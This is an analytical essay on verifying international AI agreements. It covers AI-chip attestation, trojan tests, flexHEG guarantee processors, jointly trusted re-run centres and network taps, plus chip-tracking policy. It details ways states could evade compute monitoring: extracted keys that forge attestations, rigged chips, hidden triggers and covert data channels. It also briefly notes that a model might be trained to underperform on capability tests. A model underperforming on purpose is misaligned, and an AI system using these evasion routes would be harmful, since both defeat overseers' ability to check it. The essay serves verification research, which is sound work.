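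By the same calculation as before, finding 37 of 40 changes is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. All three misses were on the newest chip. If the red team divided its changes evenly among the chips, the blue team missed three of ten on that chip, and its true miss rate there could be as high as 61%. It would have found all 30 changes on the three older chips, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 10%. An inspector who can choose the chip for an instrument therefore has good reason to choose an older one.

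The team wrongly flagged only about one cell in 3,000, but it flagged roughly 540 places to find 37 real changes, so only about 7% of its alarms were correct. An untouched chip would probably have produced alarms too, and an inspector could not accuse a host on the basis of a single alarm. A specialist would first have to re-examine each flagged cell, perhaps in a second sample of the same chip. All four chips contained planted differences, so the test did not measure how often examiners would end up condemning an unaltered chip.

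The planted changes were also stand-ins for trojans, not working switches. The rate of 37 in 40 depends heavily on which changes the red team chose, and it would not indicate an inspector's chances if a host swapped only the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues later identified. The blue team also had the design files, which an inspector might never receive.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise in which the attackers adapted as they went. Four competing blue teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure chip layouts for a 7-nanometre process against trojan insertion. A red team of three experts kept trying new trojans and new ways to insert them, and could exploit some weaknesses in even the most highly optimised layouts. The exercise took place entirely in design files, before any chip was made, and tested how well designers can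 prevent tampering, not whether an examiner would find it afterwards. It still suggests that tests with a fixed set of planted changes overstate how well a defence works, because the red team could respond to each new layout and always found something left to attack.

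## What attestation by an AI chip proves when the inspected state made or holds it

Warhead inspectors can insist on an old, simple chip because their measurement needs nothing faster. Inspectors checking how a state uses its AI data centres have to work with the chips already there, which are among the most complex ever made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how one state could check that another's AI projects follow agreed rules, such as a requirement to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it widely. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One of its proposals relies on security features inside the AI chips, so the chip would be both the inspected item and the instrument.

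### The steps of attestation

Attestation is a signed report by a device of its identity and of the software it has loaded. It usually works as follows.

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip. Nobody should be able to read the key from outside, but the chip can sign messages with it.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.
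3. When the chip starts, a small built-in program calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece does the same for the next, and so on. The chip combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
4. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge and the measurement together.
5. The inspector checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved firmware should produce.

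A typical rule for combining the hashes in step 3 is

M′ = H(M ‖ H(F))

where M is the measurement so far, F is the next piece of firmware, H is the hash function, ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end, and M′ is the new measurement. The final value depends on the order in which the pieces load as well as on their contents. The fresh challenge rules out a recorded reply.

Attestation only reports what the chip has loaded. A related feature, secure boot, stops the chip from running firmware that lacks an approved signature. Baker and colleagues want AI chips to have both, so that the approved firmware can control what the chip does and report on it. The chip's maker normally decides which firmware to approve.

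### What a correct reply establishes

A correct reply proves that someone who could use the chip's key signed that measurement after receiving the challenge. To conclude that the chip is running harmless firmware, the inspector must also assume that the key works only inside that chip, that the start-up program calculated the hashes correctly, and that the reference value belongs to firmware without a hidden switch.

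The second assumption is the weak point of any device that reports on its own firmware, including Sandia's TRIS instrument. Baker and colleagues compare this weakness to Thompson's compiler backdoor. They propose opening a sample of the chips and reading the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first.

The reply also describes the firmware at only one moment, so a state could pass the check and then load different firmware. The inspector could send challenges at random times and require a quick answer, or the chip could count the clock cycles it runs without approved firmware. An electricity meter outside the chip could help show whether the chip had run continuously.

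An inspector can know what firmware a chip runs without knowing what the chip computed, so the firmware has to record that too. Baker and colleagues propose certificates, signed by the chips, that identify the code and data behind a trained model or a set of outputs. To detect whether a state has deleted an inconvenient certificate, the chip could keep a count of them in secure storage, or the inspector could compare the certificates with the computing time available. For example, ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for 6 million, the state has to explain the other 1.2 million, or 17%.

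This accounting works only if the inspector knows how many chips there are. The state could also connect chips without the recording firmware to a cluster of chips that have it, so Baker and colleagues would make each chip require a signed certificate from its neighbours. A harder, unsolved problem is how the firmware can recognise which data in the chip's memory are the model, even if the state has disguised them.

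### When the inspected state only holds the chip

Suppose the inspected state bought its AI chips from a foreign company that the inspector trusts. The state cannot falsify the certificates or reference values, because the company issued them. But the state has the chips and can attack them physically for years in its own laboratories.

A chip's signing key is the most valuable thing the state could steal. With it, an ordinary computer could answer every challenge as if it were the chip, reporting the approved measurement with a valid signature, while the real chip ran anything the state wanted. The inspector might notice if both machines answered, but the state would prevent this by keeping the real chip from answering.

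Such protections have a mixed record against skilled attackers. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some products have improved. For example, public methods for defeating the iPhone's secure boot no longer work on phones with current software. AI chips may be less secure than phones. Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that a region of the chip used only for security would be easier to protect, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, uses a processor that also has other functions.

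In October 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. Each required access to the machine and equipment costing less than about $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail obtained keys that Intel machines use for attestation, so the researchers could produce reports that passed the normal checks although the protection had failed. TEE.fail also showed that forged processor reports could make AI work on Nvidia chips seem protected when it was not. This did not require taking a key from the AI chip, because Nvidia's protected mode also relies on the processor beside it.

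Intel and AMD replied that the features are not meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is defensible for companies whose customers mainly fear hackers and malicious software, but an arms inspector has to assume that the inspected state can carry out physical attacks. The attacks were on particular products and do not show that every chip's key can be stolen. Still, an inspector who relied on commercial attestation alone would be depending on it to withstand attacks that its makers do not claim it can withstand.

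Baker and colleagues would use tamper-evident cameras and random inspections to protect chips that the inspected state holds, much as warhead inspectors protect a stored instrument. They require the chip's security to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that the state cannot defeat it without leaving signs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that complete protection against tampering by states is unrealistic and recommends the same standard. The inspector would therefore still need regular physical access to the chips, even with remote attestation.

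Chipmakers can fix some firmware flaws with an update but usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspector who discovers a silicon flaw after a treaty takes effect will probably need another way to check.

### When the inspected state designed or made the chip

The signature is much weaker evidence if the inspected state, or a company under its control, made the chip. The state then doesn't need to break the cryptography, because it controls what the chip signs.

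| Part of attestation | What a state that only holds the chip could do | What a state that made the chip could do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Extract it by physical attack | Keep a copy from the factory |
| Certificate | Use a genuine one with a stolen key | Issue one for any device it likes |
| Measurement | Interfere with the chip while it starts | Design the chip to report the approved value whatever it runs |
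| Reference value | Nothing, if the inspector gets it from a trusted maker | Supply the value for firmware that contains a hidden switch |
| Stated speed of the chip | Run the chip faster than its rated speed | Declare a speed below the true one |

The last row matters for the accounting of computing time. If a maker declares that a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second when it can perform 1,500 trillion, certificates covering every declared hour would leave a third of its real capacity unrecorded.

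The same chip can raise different concerns depending on which state is being inspected. An American inspector checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre mostly has to worry about physical attack. If the chips are from Huawei, a Chinese company, the inspector also has to worry about their design, as does a Chinese inspector checking Nvidia chips in an American data centre. Under an agreement between the two countries, each side would therefore probably have to check chips that it did not design and that the other side had reason to rig.

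Many chips are designed by one company and manufactured by another. Baker and colleagues note that research on hardware security often assumes a dishonest factory and an honest designer, whose drawings can serve as the standard for checking the chip. If the designer is dishonest, the drawings cannot serve that purpose because they may already include a trojan.

### Baker and colleagues' conditions

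When the chip's maker is untrusted, Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant designs, from the silicon to the inspector's own software, be disclosed, checked against the real product, searched for weaknesses, and corrected where necessary. Each step that the maker could otherwise falsify needs its own check.

Both sides first need confidence that nobody kept a copy of the chips' keys when the keys were installed, and the maker must lose its usual authority to sign new firmware. Computer systems commonly let the owner cancel an old key and install another, so the inspector could approve firmware instead of the maker. A new key solves the problem only if it is secret. A dishonest designer could make the chip generate keys that look random but that the designer can predict, so the inspector would still have to examine the circuit.

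The two states would also produce the reference values jointly. They could simulate a correct start-up with the agreed firmware on a computer that keeps the inspected state's private code confidential, and record the resulting measurement. This would prevent the maker from supplying a value for different firmware. The simulation computer must itself have a trustworthy design, so a commercial machine from the same maker would be unsuitable. A joint reference value also would not protect against a chip that reports the agreed value while running other code.

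Only an examination of the hardware can address the risk that the chip contains a backdoor. The inspector has to establish that the manufactured chip matches the maker's layout, that the layout matches the written design, and that the design itself has no backdoor. To check the layout, the inspector might try to repeat the maker's conversion of the design, but Baker and colleagues point out that the conversion software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to lay out one chip and may not produce the same layout twice.

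An inspector could reduce the work by concentrating on the region of the chip that holds the keys and controls start-up, and the maker would not have to disclose the rest of a valuable design. But the inspector would then have to confirm that this region really controls the chip and is not a decoy beside the circuit that does.

The chip's true speed is easier to check. The inspector can estimate it by comparing the new chip with known ones running the same task. For a precise figure, the inspector has to work out from the circuit how many operations the chip can perform in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed independently.

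Baker and colleagues also considered the software between the firmware and the AI program. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and specialists have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A hypervisor, which keeps the other programs on a computer apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines. One security specialist they interviewed thought a hypervisor that small could be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive review.

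Their study draws on 18 interviews and existing literature. Nobody has built the complete system. They expect attestation by AI chips to remain open to circumvention until there is major progress, but they acknowledge that existing features may prove secure enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing AI chips can withstand a well-resourced state.

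### How many chips to open

Inspectors would open a random sample of the chips. If the state has altered 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. This probability barely depends on the size of the whole stock, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample.

Sampling suits AI data centres better than warhead instruments in one respect, because a state needs thousands of chips to run a large secret AI project, whereas a single altered chip in an instrument could hide every decoy. If the state altered 5,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At $30,000 a chip, 59 chips cost about $1.8 million and 300 cost $9 million, which is little for a large data centre. The advantage disappears if one altered chip can produce attestations for unmonitored chips elsewhere in the cluster.

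Examining the chips is the expensive part. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by removing layers from many copies at once, so that each copy exposes a different layer. This works well if every chip contains the same alteration, but badly if only a few do. Suppose 1% of the chips are altered, the alteration is visible on one layer out of 100, and the inspector looks at one random layer of each chip. Each chip then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the alteration, and the inspector needs about 30,000 chips, worth $900 million, for a 95% chance of finding it.

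All these figures depend on the examiner recognising an alteration, which published imaging methods cannot yet guarantee for circuits as fine as those in current AI chips.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 AI chip and to submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with its performance reduced to meet American export limits, and had announced about two weeks earlier that it expected to resume sales. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI specialists had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

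Nvidia denied the accusation. In a statement reported the following week (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), it also rejected suggestions from American commentators and policymakers that exported chips should have a remote off switch. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit such features.

Attestation could not have settled this. Nvidia's chips can sign reports about their firmware, but Nvidia put the keys in the chips and decides which firmware is genuine. A Chinese examiner would need the same things as an inspector checking another state's chips, starting with the chip's design, which Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to disclose.

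China did have two advantages over such an inspector. Chinese buyers owned the chips and could take apart as many as they wanted. They could also disconnect a data centre from outside networks, which would block remote commands for the chips to shut down or report their location. Disconnection would not prevent a shutdown triggered by the chip's own clock, though a supplier would gain little from shutting down its customers' chips on a fixed date.

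### Proposals to locate exported chips

American lawmakers continued to ask for the location function that had made China suspicious. In May 2025 they introduced the Chip Security Act to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and signals from the chips. The company attestations are declarations made by people and involve no cryptography.

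Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a challenge quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip, so the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion also causes delay. The method fails if the chip's secret key can be extracted, because a smuggler could then leave a small computer in Singapore to answer with the key while using the chip in China.

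When attestation is used to catch smuggled chips, the main threat is physical attack by the holder. The American government can get the design and the reference values from an American company, and a smuggler usually has fewer resources than a state. A method too weak for a treaty might therefore still catch many of these chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,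 a research centre in Washington, had concluded in September that signals from the chips would also be the cheapest option.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes 2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from data about the servers and from communication delays. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for noncompliance. A smuggler can leave the software off a diverted server, so the tool helps most if someone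 investigates every chip that stops reporting.

Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November after reports of ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes criticism from both parties of how the government had policed chip sales. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 11 November 2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed approved including it in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year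 for half a century.

The act would let the American government locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. That requirement would come much closer to the remote off switch that Nvidia rejected in 2025, and it would give foreign buyers a stronger reason to demand their own examination of the chip.

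## Verification modules for AI accelerators that both states can check

An inspector may be unable to rely on an AI chip's own attestation because the inspected state designed or holds the chip. The inspector could instead rely on a separate, much simpler device that the two states could design together. Researchers have proposed three such systems. One adds a small processor to every AI chip, another re-runs part of the host's work in a data centre that both states trust, and the most recent records the traffic entering and leaving the host's own data centre.

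### A guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the study. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small computer, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, read some of the chip's internal state, and sign statements about the chip's work.

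The enclosure protects the signing key and the circuits from a host that has the device in its own building. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit wipes the key and all other secrets. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

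Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages and combine their records. Thousands of them could jointly confirm that a company trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the actual number. They could confirm roughly where a chip is, or that a model runs only on approved chips. They could also confirm a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might have trained the model to do badly, and Petrie and colleagues regard preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

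### Who sets the rules

The guarantee processor could just report, or it could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training project that lacks a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states that must agree. They suggest that each processor might have to block its chip unless it installs a firmware update about every three months.

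That schedule would give a lot of power to whoever approves the updates. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which works well if approval is needed to stop a chip. But if a chip stops by default when its update is missing, each approving state could shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval. A host that objects to a remote off switch would object to this schedule for the same reason.

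### Making and checking the guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that any state can audit it. The companion study by Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers how rival states could come to trust the design. The states could adapt an existing open design such as OpenTitan, a security chip. But a published design can still contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A detailed international review might settle these doubts, but very suspicious states could insist on a new joint design in which engineers justify every choice to their partners.

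If the states cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. Both processors would handle the same data, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in one processor could not falsify a report unless the other processor produced the same false output. However, either bloc could build its processor to produce a different output on command, which would lock the other side's chips. Both sides would also need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think the states could accept an increase in cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

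Aarne and Petrie think engineers could probably adapt an existing design for the processor. The enclosure is more likely to need a new joint design, because mathematical proof works much less well for a physical barrier than for a logic design.

An international body would watch the factory through cameras and resident staff from each bloc. A different organisation would test every processor, and specialists would examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more closely. They would give these devices unexpected inputs, trigger their tamper response, and compare detailed images of at least some of the devices' chips with the approved design. If the states fitted 4 million AI chips with the device, the specialists would examine about 4,000 devices.

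If a cheat altered n devices, the chance of the sample including at least one would be about 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 altered devices and 95% for 3,000, but only 0.1% for one. A host would need many altered devices to train a large model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie point out that it might need to compromise only one to extract a powerful model that the system was meant to confine. Sampling at the factory gives almost no protection against extraction, so the enclosure has to resist tampering by the host's specialists for as long as the chip is in use.

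### A jointly trusted data centre

The inspector could instead check the host's declared work by rerunning a sample of it. The host would declare every job its AI chips had run, and the inspector would choose some at random. A separate data centre would rerun them and compare the results with the declared ones. If the results matched and the declared jobs accounted for nearly all the available computing time, little time would be left for a secret project.

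Scher and Thiergart say that all parties must be confident that this data centre will not leak the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues envisage small clusters that both states can physically secure. They would also use sensors such as power meters in the host's data centre to estimate the total amount of computing done there.

The re-run would need fast AI chips, and under an agreement between the United States and China the best candidates would come from companies in one state or the other. If the data centre used American chips to check American work, a hidden function could recognise a marked job and report a match without doing the calculation, and the Chinese inspectors would see only the match. If the same chips checked Chinese work, they could store China's model until an American technician came to repair them. China would therefore worry about a false result in the first case and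 a leak in the second, the same concerns that authentication and certification address in a warhead instrument.

A hidden trigger would be harder to block in these modules than in a warhead instrument. An engineer can remove a detector's spare connectors and shield it from radio signals, but the host has to supply the model, data and code for every job, and could hide a trigger of any length among billions of numbers. The inspector could submit some jobs with deliberately wrong results, as in a challenge measurement, but the module would correctly reject them because they would not contain the trigger. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data that can fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

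A joint data centre would need far fewer chips than the facilities it checks, so both states could post guards beside its chips and destroy some for examination. It could also re-run each job on chips from two rival manufacturers. But Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and think work on it must start early if governments are to have it when they need it.

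### Recording the traffic without a jointly trusted chip

Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build complex chips that rival states can both trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) supports his view. It reviews the ways of checking how a chip was made and finds that no single technique provides enough protection. Cankaya describes an alternative in a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

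1. The inspector installs network taps on the links between the host's AI servers and the outside world. A tap copies traffic without interrupting it. These taps calculate a hash of each group of data packets and send only the hashes to the inspector.
2. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the taps send. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the taps have leaked nothing else.
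3. The host keeps the original data, together with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The host must enter the matching data into an isolated room of computers inside its own facility.
5. At least three small clusters re-run the declared work. The host trusts one of them, the inspector another, and a third state the last. The system releases a verdict only if all of them agree.

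Because the inspector already holds the hashes, the host cannot replace a record later. If the host produces data that do not match the hash, it fails the check.

The taps build on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which describes a gateway that also removes hidden messages from the traffic. A host could encode a secret in the intervals between packets, so the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some packet fields should be random, and whoever chose their values could use them to send a message, so the two states generate the numbers together. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable if at least one side chose honestly.

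Both states need to trust only the parts that control where the data go. The simplest optical splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together. It contains no logic that could hide a switch, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Other optical parts let light travel in only one direction.

Each side also needs its own trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work as claimed for that side to believe the result. Cankaya keeps this small by separating checking from calculation. A minimal computer made by the inspector's own state would give the declared inputs to a much faster AI chip, which the inspector need not trust. The computer would withhold the host's declared output from the chip and compare it with the chip's result, so the chip could not copy the expected answer. This protection would weaken if the host had made the chip, because the host could hide the answer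 among the inputs for the chip to copy. The inspector should therefore choose a chip from another supplier.

### How much a sample can show

Re-running all the work would take about as much computing as doing it the first time, so Cankaya relies on sampling. The arithmetic is the same as for opening a sample of chips. If a check never misses a violation in the work it covers, 3,000 clean checks rule out a violation rate above 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

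Cankaya also considers replacing the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the host prove it did a calculation as declared without revealing the secret data. He assumes a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. One chip needs about 803 seconds to produce a proof for a fairly small language model, so it can produce about 108 a day. The last column shows his limits multiplied by the number of daily requests.

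| Chips producing proofs | Proofs per day | Violation rate ruled out by a clean day, at 95% confidence | Requests that could still break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 110 | Above 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | About 1,100 | Above 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | About 11,000 | Above 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | About 108,000 | Above 0.0028% | 480,000 |

Even a small percentage of a very large fleet can do a lot of work, and 4.8 million forbidden requests a day might be enough for a serious violation. The inspector is more likely to catch a host that keeps cheating. With 11,000 checks a day, a host that broke the rules in one request in 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of being caught on any one day and a 96% chance within a month.

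The figures are less favourable for larger models. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would cost ten times as much. The figures also hold only if the checks are perfect. Confirming that a request went to an approved model is straightforward, but deciding whether the answer helped with a forbidden use requires judgement. If the reviewing software recognised only half of such violations, the inspector would need twice as many samples.

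Cankaya assumes that a host wants to keep its cheating secret, so a single detection would be a serious setback. But computers make innocent errors, and a host could blame a failed check on a malfunction. He therefore wants the two states to measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on how an investigation would proceed. The draft does not specify this procedure.

### What the network taps cannot yet do

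The taps cover only the data centres where the inspector has installed them. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing resources from the scope of their gateway, and the working draft has no solution for them either. A host could comply in its known facilities and train a forbidden model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory, because a secret building might escape notice and many small data centres could train one model together. Baker and colleagues would add intelligence gathering, staff interviews and whistleblower protection.

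Even in a known data centre, the taps record results leaving the building but don't record every calculation inside it, so a host could do secret work and send out a very short answer by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya recommends jamming and filters to limit such channels to less than a few thousand bits a second, because he considers it unrealistic to block them entirely.

For now, the authorised output is a larger channel for leaking data. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend slightly on the order of addition, and a re-run may not reproduce the original exactly. If the inspector tolerates small differences, the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the fragment of text a language model produces at each step. A fleet of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each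 could then leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They describe this as a worst case.

Cankaya argues that an exact re-run is possible if the host records the chip type, the software and the number of requests processed together, and he has demonstrated this on one small model. Cankaya and colleagues identify the tolerance as the gateway's main weakness, and it will remain so until exact re-runs work for the largest models.

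The host also faces a risk, because the inspector's computers in the auditing room would handle the host's models and its customers' data. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter. The inspector could also send out one bit at a time by making its computer disagree with the others, so the states would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

Other open questions are more basic, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Monitoring the training of a large model would require taps around a whole cluster or on its much faster internal links.

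### Who makes, examines and holds each module

The three designs place trust in different parts.

| | FlexHEG | Jointly trusted data centre | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A supervised factory, or each bloc makes one of two processors | Probably commercial chipmakers | Each side makes its own checking computers |
| Who examines it | An international body and member states, by sampling | Both states | Both states examine the optical parts |
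| Who handles it last | The host, which runs the data centre | Neither side alone, if the joint guard holds | The inspector installs it, but it stays in the host's building |
| What must work honestly | The guarantee processor, its firmware, the tamper detector and the enclosure | The AI chips, their software and the guards | Each side's own computer, the optical parts and the guarded perimeter |

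The network taps ease the dispute over last private access better than the other designs. A host that supplies a warhead instrument wants to examine it alone because a hidden transmitter could reveal its secrets. With the taps, the host can check everything the inspector receives, so it has less reason to open them. It would still want to look for a hidden transmitter, but the two sides could do that together.

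The taps stay in the host's building for years, much as New START detectors stayed at the host's airport. A host that could alter an inspector's tap unnoticed could make it hash false traffic. Cankaya would therefore keep the cables and everyone who enters under constant watch. He also trusts a chip only if the state relying on it made it at home. The United States and China could meet that condition for simple chips, but many smaller states would need an ally to make theirs.

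### What the nuclear precedents support

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that AI agreements resembling past agreements on sensitive technology are about as verifiable as those were. This gives limited assurance about an agreement that depends on a jointly trusted instrument, because no state has yet used such an instrument to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads.

Cankaya argues that three decades of nuclear verification work failed to produce a mutually trusted electronic system, except for extremely simple chips. This is fair if trust means proof that no hidden switch exists. But the Russian-built AVNG and the UK–Norway instrument show that suspicious states can agree on a design, exchange documents and get a prototype working. This is better evidence that states could jointly design a guarantee processor than that they could trust the finished one.

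That work has moved more slowly than AI verification requires. The AVNG took more than seven years from contract to demonstration and produced one instrument. The UK–Norway partners built two prototypes and still called their instrument a research tool after eight years. FlexHEG could require millions of devices. Cankaya wants to deploy the taps within weeks or months, but he acknowledges that securing the supply of the signal processors inside optical equipment takes years, even for one state's own use.

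A module for AI accelerators would also have to process data much faster. The Apple IIe in the IBX II handled roughly 2,000 gamma rays a second, while a single 100-gigabit link can carry more than 60 million 200-byte packets a second. An old processor that specialists can fully understand could not keep up, so the inspector would have to trust faster and more complicated circuits. Cankaya and colleagues point to commercial equipment that already processes traffic at high speed, but that equipment does not have to withstand a hostile state.

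The nuclear work best supports the simplest parts of these proposals. The AVNG also sent data in only one direction between its computers, and Brotz and colleagues proposed that each state receive the result on its own electronics. Like the all-analog barrier, the optical splitters replace complicated chips with parts an inspector can examine directly.

The recorded hashes commit the host to its traffic, so the inspector can ask new questions about that traffic years later, with better software, provided the agreement obliges the host to keep the data. In a warhead instrument, by contrast, the information barrier erases the measurement, so nobody can later check a doubtful green light.

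### Prototypes, funding and talks

None of the three systems is ready for use. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG within two years and fit it to existing chips. No complete version appears to have been published since. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their gateway in software. The simulation ran at about 39 million bits a second, more than 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether optical splitters work on the fastest links.

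The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and aimed to produce working demonstrations later. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, two of flexHEG's originators, recommend an open, publicly funded research programme modelled on those of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms*, offers money for a prototype that locates chips by their response times. The prototype would help enforce export controls but would not show what the chips compute.

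The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about verification modules. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention inspections. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing testing methods does not require either side to verify the other's results.

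Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The article also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

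The three systems would do little to verify that promise, because they monitor computing in data centres, not what happens in a command post. Petrie and colleagues considered putting guarantee processors in military systems such as drones, where the processors could confirm how the software was configured. But they think it would be very difficult to prevent the host from swapping out the chip once a conflict began.
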